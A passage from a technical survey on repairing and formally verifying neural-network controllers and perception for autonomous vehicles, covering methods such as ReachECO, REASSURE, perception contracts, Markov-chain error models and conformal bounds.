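This is hard because each weight affects the output in two ways. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides its possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of the input. A weight affects both the linear functions and the borders between the regions, so the output doesn't change smoothly with the weight.

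Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore keep two copies of the weights. One copy determines which units are on, and the other computes the values. If the repair changes only one layer of the second copy, the borders stay in place and the output for each input depends linearly on the changes. Finding the smallest change is then a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly.

One of their examples is a network that outputs −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. With changes a, b and c to three of the weights, the new outputs are

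−0.5 − 0.5a and −1 − 1.5a + 1.5b + c

The first requirement means a must be at least 0.6. With a = 0.6, the second requires 1.5b + c to be at least 1.7. The repair with the smallest total change is a = 0.6, b = 17/15 and c = 0.

For ReLU networks, the method can also cover infinitely many inputs, such as every strength of fog between a clear image and a foggy one, because checking a finite number of key points is enough. The method guarantees the outputs for the chosen inputs and finds the smallest change to the repaired layer that achieves this, but it doesn't limit how much the outputs change for other inputs.

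In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) object that a small change in weights can alter a network's output on inputs far from the faulty one. Their program, REASSURE, keeps the original weights and adds a small patch network. The patch corrects the output throughout the region that contains the faulty input and fades to zero just outside it. Fu and Li prove that such a patch always exists and that it never makes a correct neighbouring region incorrect.

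They illustrate this with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1 and should output a value between 0 and 2. In the faulty region it computes 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which gives 2.6 when both inputs are 0.9. The published patch subtracts half the sum of the inputs, which lowers this output to 1.7. But at x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.4, a corner of the same region, it lowers the output from 0 to −0.3, which is below the permitted range. Adding 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ instead turns the output into 2.5x₁ − 0.5, which stays between 0 and 2 because x₁ is at least 0.2 in that region. The method itself checks every corner, or does an equivalent calculation, so the error is probably confined to the printed example.

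### Why the repair may have to act earlier

Both methods require someone to specify which outputs are wrong and what the right ones would be. This is easy for a single image but can be the hardest part of repairing a driving controller.

Suppose a car is closing on a slower one at 10 m/s, and braking can reduce the closing speed by at most 5 m/s every second. The car needs

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

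to avoid a crash. At a gap of 8 metres, no action helps. If a repair changes the output there to full braking, the car still hits the other one at about 4.5 m/s. The repair has to change a decision from more than 0.2 seconds earlier, when the gap was still over 10 metres.

The losing set is the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. In this example, it contains every state in which the gap is at most w² / (2b), where w is the closing speed and b is the maximum braking. If an engineer knows the losing set, correcting single steps is enough, because from every state outside the set, some action keeps the car outside it. But no algorithm can compute the losing set exactly for every system that combines continuous motion with discrete decisions.

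Checking a controller therefore means following the closed loop over many steps. Reachability analysis does this for whole sets of states at once. If the computed set contains no crash states, the controller is safe for every starting state the analysis covered. If it contains one, the controller may be unsafe, or the set may include states the system can't actually reach.

### How ReachECO works

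*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed reachability analysis to find which of a controller's decisions need changing. Its program, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the possible states into a finite grid of cells and take one fixed action in each cell. The experiments use networks that developers can train by gradient descent and then convert exactly into a digital circuit.

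The program works as follows:

1. It covers the starting states with boxes, each of which gives a range for every state variable. For each box, it takes the controller's action and computes a box that contains every possible next state. It also computes the states that the car can pass through on the way, so that it doesn't miss a crash between two decisions. It then cuts the new box along the cell borders and repeats the calculation.
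2. A box fails if the car could crash before the next decision or land in a state that the program already knows to be losing. At the start, the program may know only the crash states themselves.
3. For each failing box, the program tries other actions. An action is acceptable only if every box it can lead to also has an acceptable action, and so on for the required number of steps.
4. If no action is acceptable, the program goes back one step, to the box that the car came from, and looks for a way out that lasts one step longer. If every action from a box leads to losing states, it adds that box to its list of losing states.
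5. Two ways out may require different actions in the same cell. A constraint solver then looks for one action per cell that satisfies all the requirements collected so far, preferably close to the original actions. If there is no such combination, the program goes further back.
6. The program repeats the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect. It stops at a chosen time limit, or earlier if all the boxes for the next step lie inside the current ones. In that case the car can't reach any new states, so the proof holds for unlimited time.

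The closing car shows how far back this search can go. Suppose its controller decides every 0.1 seconds and never brakes, and each box is a single state. The first failure is at a gap of 0.8 metres, where even full braking comes too late. The program goes back to 1.8 metres, where the car still can't go two steps without crashing, and then to 2.8 metres, where full braking prevents a crash for three steps. The next forward analysis finds that the car crashes in the fourth step, so the program goes back further. In later rounds the car starts braking at 5.8, 7.8, 8.8 and 9.8 metres, and finally at 10.8 metres, where it avoids the crash with 0.8 metres to spare.

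If the program had been given the losing set from the start, the box at 10.8 metres would have failed at once, because without braking the next gap is 9.8 metres, which is in that set. A single change to the box's action would have fixed it.

Finally, the program adds the repair to the circuit as a patch. The patch detects when the car is in one of the changed cells and adds a stored correction to the output. In all other cells, the controller's output is unchanged. The patch resembles a runtime program that takes over from an unsafe controller, except that the engineer can check the whole patched controller before the car drives.

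### What the theorems guarantee

Kresse and colleagues prove three theorems about the procedure. The soundness theorem guarantees that if ReachECO returns a repaired controller, no drive from the chosen starting states crashes within the certified time. This guarantee depends on the boxes containing every state the car can enter.

The termination theorem guarantees that the program stops with either a certified controller or the answer "unknown". It holds because there are finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and each repair rules out at least one controller. Repeatedly retraining a network on its failures has no such guarantee, since each round can introduce new failures.

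The completeness theorem guarantees that ReachECO returns a certified controller under three conditions. Some controller on the same grid must pass all of the program's checks, the search must include that controller's action at every box it has to consider, and the constraint solver must not run out of time. Model Repair with a local optimiser doesn't have this guarantee.

The theorem is about the program's boxes, which are usually larger than the true sets of states, so a safe controller may still fail the checks. A result of "unknown" therefore doesn't prove that no safe controller exists. The repair also isn't guaranteed to be the smallest. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard even in simple finite games, so the solver spends at most 60 seconds improving a solution and then uses the best one found.

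### Adaptive cruise control

Kresse and colleagues tested ReachECO on five learned controllers that follow another car. The controllers receive the gap and the relative speed and choose an acceleration every 0.1 seconds. Before the repair, they crashed in 12 to 33 percent of simulated drives. ReachECO certified all five repaired controllers as safe for unlimited time. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861 because the reward penalises crashes heavily.

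The table compares this with other methods. The last column shows the share of states in which the controller's output changed at all.

| Method | Given the losing set? | Certified? | Time | Changed states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8.2% |
| Retraining, same controllers | yes | yes | 25 s | 96.9% |
| Retraining, ReLU network | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 47.8% |
| REASSURE patches, ReLU network | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1.2% |
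| ReachECO, full braking only | no | yes | 19 s | 12.6% |
| Fine-tuning with an STL reward, ReLU network | no | no | 47 s | 41.4% |

Retraining changed almost every output of the original controllers, even though half of the training examples were safe decisions that it was meant to preserve. Many of these changes may be tiny, but the average change was nine times as large as with ReachECO. The REASSURE patches changed the output in the fewest states, but the verification tool couldn't handle the patched network, so there is no proof for the closed loop.

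The STL fine-tuning rewarded the controller at each moment for the smallest gap so far in the drive. Kresse and colleagues ran it five times and tested ten versions of the controller from each run. Every version crashed in some simulated drives that started close to the losing set, so they didn't attempt a proof. The comparison is slightly uneven because the fine-tuning started from a different network. However, that network crashed in only 12.7 percent of drives before the repair, less often than most of the controllers that ReachECO repaired.

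The 19-second result also depends on some outside knowledge. The researchers told the program only which states were crashes, but they had it try just one alternative action, full braking, because they knew this was the safest response here. With a choice of eleven actions, the search was practical only for starting gaps of up to 30 metres instead of 100. It took 29 seconds on average when the program could add to its list of losing states, and 163 seconds when it couldn't.

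### A car that never failed in simulation

In another experiment, a simulated car must steer past two obstacles to reach a goal. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated drives. By the same calculation as for the lane-change chain, this gives 95 percent confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3 percent.

The reachability analysis nevertheless found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO changed the steering in 39 of the grid's 40,000 cells, and the new controller passed the check. The whole repair took 42 seconds. Most of the 1,453 searches for a way out went only one step ahead, but 88 went two steps and seven went three.

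The simulated drives almost never entered some of the changed cells. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller was unsafe there or the boxes were too large, so the failed check alone is not evidence that the original car would have crashed. The repair is still useful to an engineer who needs a proof, and it has little downside because it leaves nearly all of the controller's behaviour unchanged.

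### Repairing drives without a full proof

Other methods also look for earlier decisions to change, but start from individual drives. *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) uses a form of counterexample-guided augmentation. When a simulated drive breaks an STL rule, a genetic algorithm replaces part of the control signal, for example by making the car brake sooner, so that the drive satisfies the rule with as little change as possible. The method then retrains the network with the corrected drives.

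The corrected drives satisfy the rule, but the retrained network may not. The search usually finds several possible corrections, and Lyu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing among them. The table shows the share of 1,000 test drives in which two cruise controllers kept a safe distance and stayed below a speed limit.

| Controller | Before repair | Smallest safety margin | Smallest change | Random choice |
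|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Second | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |

The choice that helped the second controller most made the first one much worse. Across all six systems, which also include fuel controllers and water tanks, 12 of the 18 repairs raised the share of safe test runs and six lowered it. Lyu and colleagues suggest that poor retraining is one cause of the declines, and recommend tuning the retraining or trying another way of choosing. A developer who compares several repaired versions needs fresh test runs for the final result, because the version that scores best on one set of runs will tend to look better on that set than it is.

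A repair can also break behaviour that was already correct. In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) divide the starting states into small regions and use a verification tool to find the ones to protect, which are those from which the controller provably succeeds. Their program then makes random changes to the network's weights. It keeps a change only if sampled drives from the protected regions still succeed, and the verification tool checks every region again at the end.

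For an underwater vehicle that has to stay within a range of distances from a pipe, the tool proved 141 of 2,000 regions safe before the repair. Sampling found failures in 896 others. The repair removed the sampled failures from 730 of these, or 81.4 percent, and the tool again proved all 141 regions safe. The same search without protection for the proved regions also repaired 730 regions but lost the proof for nine of the 141.

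On the mountain car, the hill-climbing problem from the PCTL experiment, the program repaired 123 of 523 failing regions (23.5 percent) with protection and 189 without it. But the unprotected search lost the proof for 29 of the 366 regions that had one.

"Repaired" has a weaker meaning in this study than in ReachECO. A region counts as repaired if 100 sampled drives from it succeed, which still allows a failure rate of up to about 3 percent at 95 percent confidence. After the repair, the tool could prove only 173 of the underwater vehicle's 2,000 regions safe. The method is most useful when an engineer can't fix every starting state but must not break the ones that already work.

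In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) start from a single failed drive and look for the controller outputs that caused it. They replace the controller with a table of inputs and outputs and try random tables until one succeeds in simulation. They then move that table's outputs back towards the original ones, as long as the drive still succeeds. For a mountain car that reached the top too late, the final table differed from the original in 153 of 252 cells.

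This method doesn't need access to the network's weights, but its guarantee covers only one starting state in an exact, deterministic simulator. If the search fails, the researchers conclude that the fault probably lies outside the controller. That conclusion is too strong, because a random search can miss many good controllers. With 20 possible outputs in each of 252 cells, there are about 10³²⁸ possible tables, so an enormous number could succeed even if fewer than one in 1,000 do.

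### From the benchmarks to a road

ReachECO's proof covers many more drives than any of these methods, but for a much simpler setting than a public road. Its cruise-control model assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed. If both cars are doing 20 m/s with a gap of one metre, the model treats this as safe because the gap isn't shrinking. The RSS example requires 40.4 metres at the same speeds, since the car ahead might brake. To cover that possibility, the engineer would have to include the other car's braking when calculating each next box, and would probably need both cars' speeds as separate state variables.

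The benchmark also allows relative accelerations of up to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. A car with such brakes could avoid a crash from a closing speed of 141 m/s within 100 metres, using about 14 decisions. At a more realistic 8 m/s², it could handle a closing speed of at most 40 m/s in the same distance, and braking would take five seconds, or 50 decisions. Kresse and colleagues acknowledge that long searches require a lot of computation. Knowing the losing set in advance would avoid most of this computation, but more complicated traffic may have no simple formula for that set.

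The proof also requires a correct model of how the car moves. In the earlier example, the repaired car brakes at a gap of 10.8 metres, which is enough if it can brake at 5 m/s². If a wet road reduces this to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 metres and hits the other car at about 3.7 m/s. The engineer can use the lowest plausible braking value in the analysis, but the car will then brake earlier in good conditions too.

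The cruise-control benchmark has two state variables. The steering benchmark has four, as does the largest test, in which one spacecraft docks with another. The slowest repair in the docking test took just over an hour. Adding a second vehicle with its own position, direction and speed to the steering benchmark would increase the grid from 40,000 cells to 1.6 billion, if the engineer divided the new variables in the same way. The program examines only the cells that the car might reach, but in dense traffic there could still be very many.

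ReachECO also can't directly repair most large driving networks, because they don't take one fixed action in each cell of a small grid, as the controllers in these tests do. For ReLU networks, Sun and Shoukry (2021), in *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis*, build the safety rule into training instead. They divide the states and the possible control laws into finite sets and calculate which combinations could lead to an obstacle. During training, they adjust the weights so that the network uses only safe control laws in each set of states.

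Sun and Shoukry exclude a set of states from the permitted starting states if every control law could lead from that set to an obstacle. This guarantees safety without a later repair, but it doesn't guarantee that the vehicle reaches its goal, so they check that separately and retrain parts of the network if necessary. They tested the method on a real robotic vehicle. Like ReachECO, the method depends on a known model of the vehicle's motion.

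Finally, ReachECO assumes that the controller receives the exact state. If the repaired car measures a gap of 10.8 metres as 11.8 metres, it may start braking one decision too late, at a true gap of 9.8 metres, and hit the other car at about 1.4 m/s. A car that estimates distances from camera images will often make errors of this size.

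## Extending a guarantee to cameras and other sensors

Besides misjudging distances, a perception network can miss an object. If it misses a pedestrian, the predicate "a pedestrian is ahead" is false in the software, so a proof that the car brakes whenever the predicate is true doesn't cover this case. The car can drive on without violating the formula as the software evaluates it. The engineer therefore needs a second claim, about how the network's reports relate to the world, and a way to combine it with the claim about control.

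### What an engineer can specify

An engineer can define a safe gap with a formula because it depends on a few measured quantities, but nobody has such a definition of "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Even a small colour image of 360 by 200 pixels has 216,000 numbers, and a person can appear in it at any size, in any posture, or half hidden behind a parked car. A life-size photograph on the side of a bus can produce almost the same pixels as a real person, so no formula over a single image could always tell them apart.

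Describing the images that a network will receive is no easier. Wing (2022), in *Trustworthy AI*, warns of circular reasoning, because an engineer who specifies unseen data may rely on the same assumptions used to build the network. In practice, engineers specify weaker properties.

A common requirement is robustness to small perturbations, which means the network gives the same answer for every image whose pixels differ from those of a given image by at most a set amount. Interval analysis can prove this by computing a range for the value of every unit in the network. In an example from Wing's slides, pixel p lies between 4 and 6, pixel q lies between 1 and 5, and a unit computes 2p + 3q, so its value lies between 11 and 27. The analysis continues through the layers until it has a range for each possible answer's score. If the lowest score for the current answer is above the highest score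 for any other, no permitted change can alter the answer.

A robust network can still be wrong, for example if it misses a pedestrian in the original image and in every similar image. Robustness also covers only small perturbations, and a pedestrian who takes one step changes many pixels by large amounts.

Engineers can also require consistency over several frames. Timed quality temporal logic and its successor, spatio-temporal perception logic, apply temporal operators to lists of detected objects and their confidence scores. A rule might require that a pedestrian detected with confidence above 0.7 in the middle of the image is detected again in each of the next five frames. Developers can check this on unlabeled recordings, because the rule only compares the network's outputs with one another. The check finds pedestrians whom the network detects and then misses in a later frame, but not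 those it never detects.

Bounding the error requires comparing the network's output with the truth, which takes labelled images or a simulator. An error bound is the most useful of these properties for a proof about the whole car, but only if the network outputs something that can be compared with the truth. A network that turns images directly into steering commands doesn't output an estimate of the gap, so engineers have no estimation error to bound.

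### Error rates in a Markov chain

Boeing's experimental network TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position from a camera image so that a controller can keep it on the centre line of a taxiway. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) replaces the camera and the network with a table of measured error rates to check the whole system without analysing the network's 24 layers.

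They divided the distance from the centre line into five ranges and the heading into three. Then they ran the network on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often each true value led to each estimate. Such a table of counts is called a confusion matrix. The one for the heading, converted to percentages, looks like this:

| True heading | Images | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
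|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

These percentages become the transition probabilities of a Markov chain. In each step, the network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, the controller chooses to go straight or turn left or right, and the aircraft moves. PRISM then calculates the probability that the aircraft ends up more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns by more than 35 degrees.

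The paper shows these results only as graphs, but it prints the whole chain, so readers can calculate them. An aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight leaves the taxiway within five moves with probability 0.033 and turns too far with probability 0.041. These are not realistic accident rates, because the chain has only five positions and a single wrong turn moves the aircraft from one to the next. But the calculation shows which perception errors matter most. About 95 percent of the excessive turns happen when the aircraft is already heading right, usually because the network judges that it is heading left and the controller turns it further right.

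The analysis assumes that the images are representative and that conditions stay the same. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) tested how much the light matters by separating bright and dark images. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25 percent of the bright images but 53.87 percent of the dark ones. They built a chain for each condition and calculated the worst-case probability of an error over 40 steps, for an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight with probability at least 0.9.

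| Steps 1 to 20 | Steps 21 to 40 | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 0.030 |
| Bright | Dark | 0.323 |
| Dark | Bright | 0.368 |
| Dark | Dark | 0.551 |
| Pooled | Pooled | 0.307 |

The pooled chain treats the light as if it changed at random from one step to the next. Its result is about ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for the dark.

Watson and colleagues can still bound the probability of an error when nobody knows in advance how the light will change. They look for a condition on the aircraft's position that holds again after each stretch of 20 steps, whatever the light, and that limits the probability of an error in each stretch to ε. The probability of an error over k stretches, in any order, is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ. With ε = 0.02, for example, the bound for ten stretches is about 0.18.

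### Choosing a controller for an imperfect network

An engineer can also use the error rates to design the controller. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) start with a Markov chain that assumes perfect perception, add the network's measured errors, and search for controllers that satisfy PCTL requirements.

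In one example, a robot moves between waypoints while a network predicts whether the robot is about to collide with another moving object. The robot must finish its journey without a collision with probability at least 0.9, and preferably quickly. Before each move, the controller decides whether to go or wait.

This decision depends on the prediction and on quick checks of how far to trust it. One check is whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8. For one of the two classes, predictions that passed this check were right 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for those that failed. The controller can therefore act on predictions that pass and be more careful with those that fail. With one check, the controller has four waiting probabilities to set. The researchers varied each in steps of 0.1 and used PRISM to evaluate the resulting 14,641 combinations.

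Calinescu and colleagues' second example is a car that drives itself but may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, and the controller chooses among eight combinations of visual, acoustic and vibrating alerts. The requirements limit both the total risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip. When the researchers designed controllers as if the network were always right, none met both limits.

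If the error rates are exact, adding another check provably never makes the best available controller worse, because the controller can ignore the check. In practice, each check divides the test images into smaller groups, which makes the measured error rates less certain.

### Errors that repeat

The TaxiNet chain draws a new, independent perception error at every step. This can make a dangerous system look extremely safe.

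Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames, independently each time. The probability that it misses the same pedestrian in ten frames in a row is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. Now suppose that one pedestrian in a thousand is of a kind the network never detects, perhaps because of unusual clothing. The probability of ten misses in a row is then about one in a thousand, ten million times higher. The average miss rate per frame rises only from 10 to 10.09 percent, so a developer who looks at that average is unlikely to notice.

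The same problem affects a safeguard in the TaxiNet system. A check rejects images that resemble those on which the network makes large errors, and the system then takes another image. After ten rejections in a row, it goes into a safe mode. The check rejects 17.9 percent of images, so in the chain the probability of ten rejections in a row is about 3 in 100 million. Păsăreanu and colleagues regard this low probability as a sign that the safeguard works well, but if low sun causes the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine as well.

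The braking model by Cleaveland and colleagues, described earlier, includes some of this dependence by making the probability of detecting the obstacle depend on its distance and on whether the network detected it in recent frames. The car reacts only if at least two of the last three frames contain a detection. If the network misses the obstacle in 10 percent of frames, independently, this condition fails 2.8 percent of the time. If the average stays at 10 percent but each miss is followed by another half the time, the condition fails 7.8 percent of the time, and the chance that a given set of ten consecutive frames are all misses is about 1 in 5,000.

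A short memory still doesn't represent a pedestrian whom the network can never detect. To model one, the engineer can add a random choice at the start of the chain that, with probability 0.001, makes the pedestrian undetectable for the whole encounter. PRISM then returns a probability of about 0.001 for ten misses in a row.

Estimating that 0.001 requires many different pedestrians, no matter how many frames show each one. As with the school buses, a bound of one in 1,000 requires 2,995 different pedestrians with no complete misses, so 30,000 frames of 100 pedestrians would not be enough.

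Adding a second sensor helps less if both sensors tend to fail in the same conditions. Suppose a camera and a laser scanner each miss an obstacle in 1 percent of frames. If the misses were independent, both would fail together once in 10,000 frames. But suppose it rains heavily 2 percent of the time, and each sensor's miss rate is 30 percent in heavy rain and about 0.4 percent otherwise. Each sensor still misses the obstacle in about 1 percent of frames overall, but even if the misses are independent within each weather condition, both sensors fail together about once in 550 frames.

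### Perception contracts

A perception contract specifies which estimates the network may output for each true state, without assigning a probability to each error. The network's actual estimates must stay within these limits (conformance), and the controller must keep the car safe for every estimate within them (correctness). An engineer can prove correctness from a model of the car but has to test conformance on data.

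For example, the closing car from the section on neural controllers gets one metre closer between decisions and has to start braking while the gap is at least 10 metres. Suppose the contract allows the estimated gap to be off by up to one metre. The controller is then safe if it brakes as soon as the estimate falls below 12 metres. While the estimate is 12 metres or more, the true gap is at least 11 metres, so it will still be at least 10 metres at the next decision. The drawback is that the car sometimes brakes when the true gap is almost 13 metres.

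While the car is driving, the software has only an estimate of the car's state, not the true state. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore use the contract in reverse. From each estimate, their program calculates which true states could have produced it, selects the riskiest, and has the controller act as if the car were in that state. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the network always conforms to the contract and an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one.

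The method was tested in the CARLA simulator on a car that uses cameras to stay in its lane and follow another vehicle. One network detects the vehicle and another detects the lane. The reversed contract was learned from about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states, collected during three hours of driving in 20 weather conditions.

The 54 test scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car completed all of them safely. With the real networks, it completed the nine in clear weather and failed in all 45 with fog or rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drives by an average of 2.8 percent.

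Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining 12 failures to estimates that violated the contract. The steering controller evidently mattered too, because nine of these failures occurred with one controller, three with another and none with the third.

On data outside the training set, the contract held for 91.2 percent of estimates, but the proof covers only drives with no violations. If violations were independent, a drive with only 25 estimates would have a 10 percent chance of containing none. Violations probably cluster, so the real chance may be higher. The 33 recoveries are good evidence from simulation that the method helps, though the proof probably doesn't apply to many of them.

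A bound on distance errors also doesn't cover a vehicle that the network misses completely. If "no vehicle detected" could mean a vehicle at any distance, the riskiest possible state is always an imminent crash, so the car can never drive. The contract must also limit how long the network can miss a vehicle. For example, it could require the network to detect every vehicle within 60 metres at least once in any five consecutive frames. The controller can then remember the last detection and allow for up to four missed frames.

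Contracts can also identify when a system shouldn't operate. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies them to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and finds conditions, such as a low sun, that could make the system unsafe. But Watson and colleagues note that a contract gives no measure of safety once the network breaks it.

### Planning with a probability for each estimate

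A planner can also work with the probability of each possible error. In 2018, Susmit Jha and three colleagues published chance-constrained temporal logic, which extends STL with predicates that require a quantity to be above zero with at least a chosen probability.

For the earlier distance rule, the required gap at 20 m/s is 40.375 metres. Suppose the camera estimates a gap of 45 metres, with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 2 metres. The true gap is then large enough with probability 0.9896, so the car narrowly fails a requirement of 0.99. The planner can turn the requirement into an ordinary inequality,

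estimated gap ≥ 40.375 + 2.326 × 2 ≈ 45.03

where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to 99 percent. It can then search for a path that satisfies all such inequalities and the temporal operators around them.

The probability applies to each predicate at each moment, so a rule that covers several moments needs more margin. If the car must keep a safe gap at ten moments with an overall probability of at least 0.99, requiring 0.999 at each moment is enough. This raises the minimum estimated gap to 46.6 metres.

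Calinescu and colleagues point out that Jha and colleagues' approach assumes the uncertainty is known and covers only linear models of perception. A network doesn't supply a reliable standard deviation. Li, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties*, estimate one by having several networks measure the gap to the car ahead from camera images. Their cruise controller then plans with chance constraints. The estimate is useful when the networks disagree, but networks trained on similar images may all make the same mistake with high confidence.

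Large errors can also be more common than a normal distribution predicts. Suppose the network measures the distance to the wrong vehicle in one frame in 200 and overestimates the gap by 20 metres. The 46.6-metre rule should fail at most once in 1,000 frames, but these mistakes alone could make it fail five times in 1,000.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction gives an error bound without assuming a particular distribution. A developer measures N errors on a calibration set and sorts them from smallest to largest. For a bound that should hold with 95 percent probability, the developer takes the error at position 0.95 × (N + 1), rounded up. With 99 errors, this is the 95th smallest. The method assumes the new error is exchangeable with the old ones, which means it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking.

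For a whole drive, the bound has to hold at every moment. Dividing the 5 percent chance of failure among 90 moments leaves 0.056 percent for each, and a bound with that small a chance of failure requires at least 1,799 calibration drives. These bounds also tend to be very wide, which makes it hard to prove anything about the car.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) use the fact that perception errors depend on where the car is. They divide the states into a few regions, split the guarantee's 5 percent failure probability among them, and bound the error in each. A reachability analysis then uses the bound for whichever region the car is in.

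They first tested this on the mountain car, with a network that estimates the car's position from an image. With seven regions, the bounds held throughout 95.2 percent of 2,000 test drives. The sets of states the car could reach were 21 percent smaller in total than with the best earlier method, which varies the bound over time. However, the analysis took 256 hours, compared with 48 for the earlier method.

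The second test used a model racing car that drives around a corner using a laser scanner. The analysis showed that the car stays at least 21 centimetres from the walls, compared with 20 for the earlier method. The bounds held in 97.5 percent of test drives. The analysis took 212 hours of computation for five seconds of driving.

A 95 percent guarantee also allows one drive in 20 to leave the computed sets. A conformal bound that fails in at most one drive in a million needs at least 999,999 calibration drives, so these bounds can't replace the enormous amount of testing that rare accidents require.

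The method in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how much each pixel can vary when objects in the scene change position or shape within given limits. It then passes these ranges through the controller and the model of the car's motion. The result covers every change within the limits, but the engineer needs a model that predicts the image from the state, and the result covers snow only if that model includes it.

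### When conditions change

A conformal bound can fail when conditions differ from those used for calibration. Suppose a developer calibrates a camera in clear weather, where its distance errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre. The 95 percent bound is then about 1.96 metres. If fog doubles the standard deviation, only about 67 percent of errors fall within that bound. The reachability analysis is still correct for those errors, but it does not cover the rest.

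Even when the calibration data includes fog, a bound can have high average coverage and still fail often in fog. For example, if 10 percent of drives are in fog, a bound that holds in every clear drive and half the foggy ones has an average coverage of 95 percent. The developer has to calibrate for fog separately, as Watson and colleagues separated bright and dark images.

Geng and colleagues blurred the images in their mountain-car experiment after training the network, and they describe the experiment as a test under a shift in conditions. The calibration drives had the same blur as the test drives, so the experiment shows that the bounds work if developers calibrate in the new conditions. It does not test what happens when the blur appears after calibration.

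Fan et al. (2025), in *Online Controller Synthesis for Robot Collision Avoidance*, give an example of a later change. They chose a controller that completes a robot's journey without a collision with probability 93.51 percent, given the network's measured error rates. When they measured the network again on new data and kept the same controller, the probability fell to 78.78 percent. Their solution is to put the new rates into the chain and choose a new controller. A car that does this also needs a monitor to detect the change, and it can't estimate the new rates until it has enough labelled data from the new conditions.

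### What the repairs can do for perception

Model Repair can't improve a network by changing its confusion matrix. In the TaxiNet chain, an optimiser could raise the probability of recognising a straight heading from 0.675 to 0.95, and PRISM would then calculate that the aircraft is safer, but the network would make the same mistakes as before. An engineer therefore shouldn't mark the network's error rates as controllable, just as they shouldn't mark other drivers' reactions as controllable in the lane-change chain.

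The engineer can still use the calculation to set a target for retraining. If misses are independent and occur at rate m, the two-out-of-three vote in the braking example fails with probability 3m² − 2m³, which is 2.8 percent at a miss rate of 10 percent. To reduce this to 1 percent, the miss rate has to fall to 5.9 percent. If misses tend to repeat, the target has to be lower. The engineer can also use Model Repair to change the controller's decisions while leaving the network's error rates fixed, which is close to what Calinescu and colleagues do.

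The methods that repair a network's weights can correct its output for chosen images, but nobody can give them every image of a pedestrian.

The effect of Data Repair depends on whether the engineer changes the training images or the images used to measure errors. Deleting the dark images from the TaxiNet test data would raise the measured heading accuracy from 70 to 91 percent and lower the calculated probability of an error from 0.307 to 0.030, but an aircraft in the dark would still have an error probability of up to 0.551. The deletion is legitimate only if the operator also stops using the system in the dark.

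Adding training images is more promising, and the Markov chain can help the developer choose them. Since most excessive turns in the TaxiNet chain begin with an aircraft heading right, the developer could start by collecting more images of that situation. After retraining, the developer has to measure the error rates again on separate images and retest any contract or conformal bound for the old network.

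Developers can add only the kinds of pedestrian they know the network misses. To find others, they can search for moments when a laser scanner detects an object but the camera network reports nothing. They can then have people label those images, since another vision network may miss the same pedestrians.

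## Deciding what a repaired model's guarantee covers

A developer who says that a driving model satisfies its safety rules might mean that a planner obeyed the rules in most test scenes, or that a cruise controller provably never hits a car that keeps a constant speed. An assessor, such as an engineer at a regulator, can ask seven questions to find out what the claim covers.

| Question | Evidence that answers it | A bad answer |
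|---|---|---|
| Which formula? | the formula, a reason for each threshold, and example drives that pass and fail | "It obeys the traffic rules" |
| About which model? | a list of its states, variables and actions | a model without distances, for a rule about distance |
| Learned from which data? | the number and origin of the drives, and how often cars reached each state | relative weights without a count |
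| With which permitted changes? | everything the repair could change, and everything it did change | other drivers' reactions are on the list |
| Under which assumptions about the road? | a range for each assumption, with measurements | "Normal conditions" |
| Rechecked how? | a new check of every rule, using the final numbers and fresh data | the optimiser found a solution |
| Is the checked model the software that drives? | a proof or test that both choose the same actions | the model only summarises how a network drives |

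After Data Repair, the lane-change car's developer could truthfully report that the model satisfies two rules, including the main one with its three-step limit. But a reader would have to ask which changes the repair was permitted to make to learn that the solver had deleted almost every drive in which the car slowed down.

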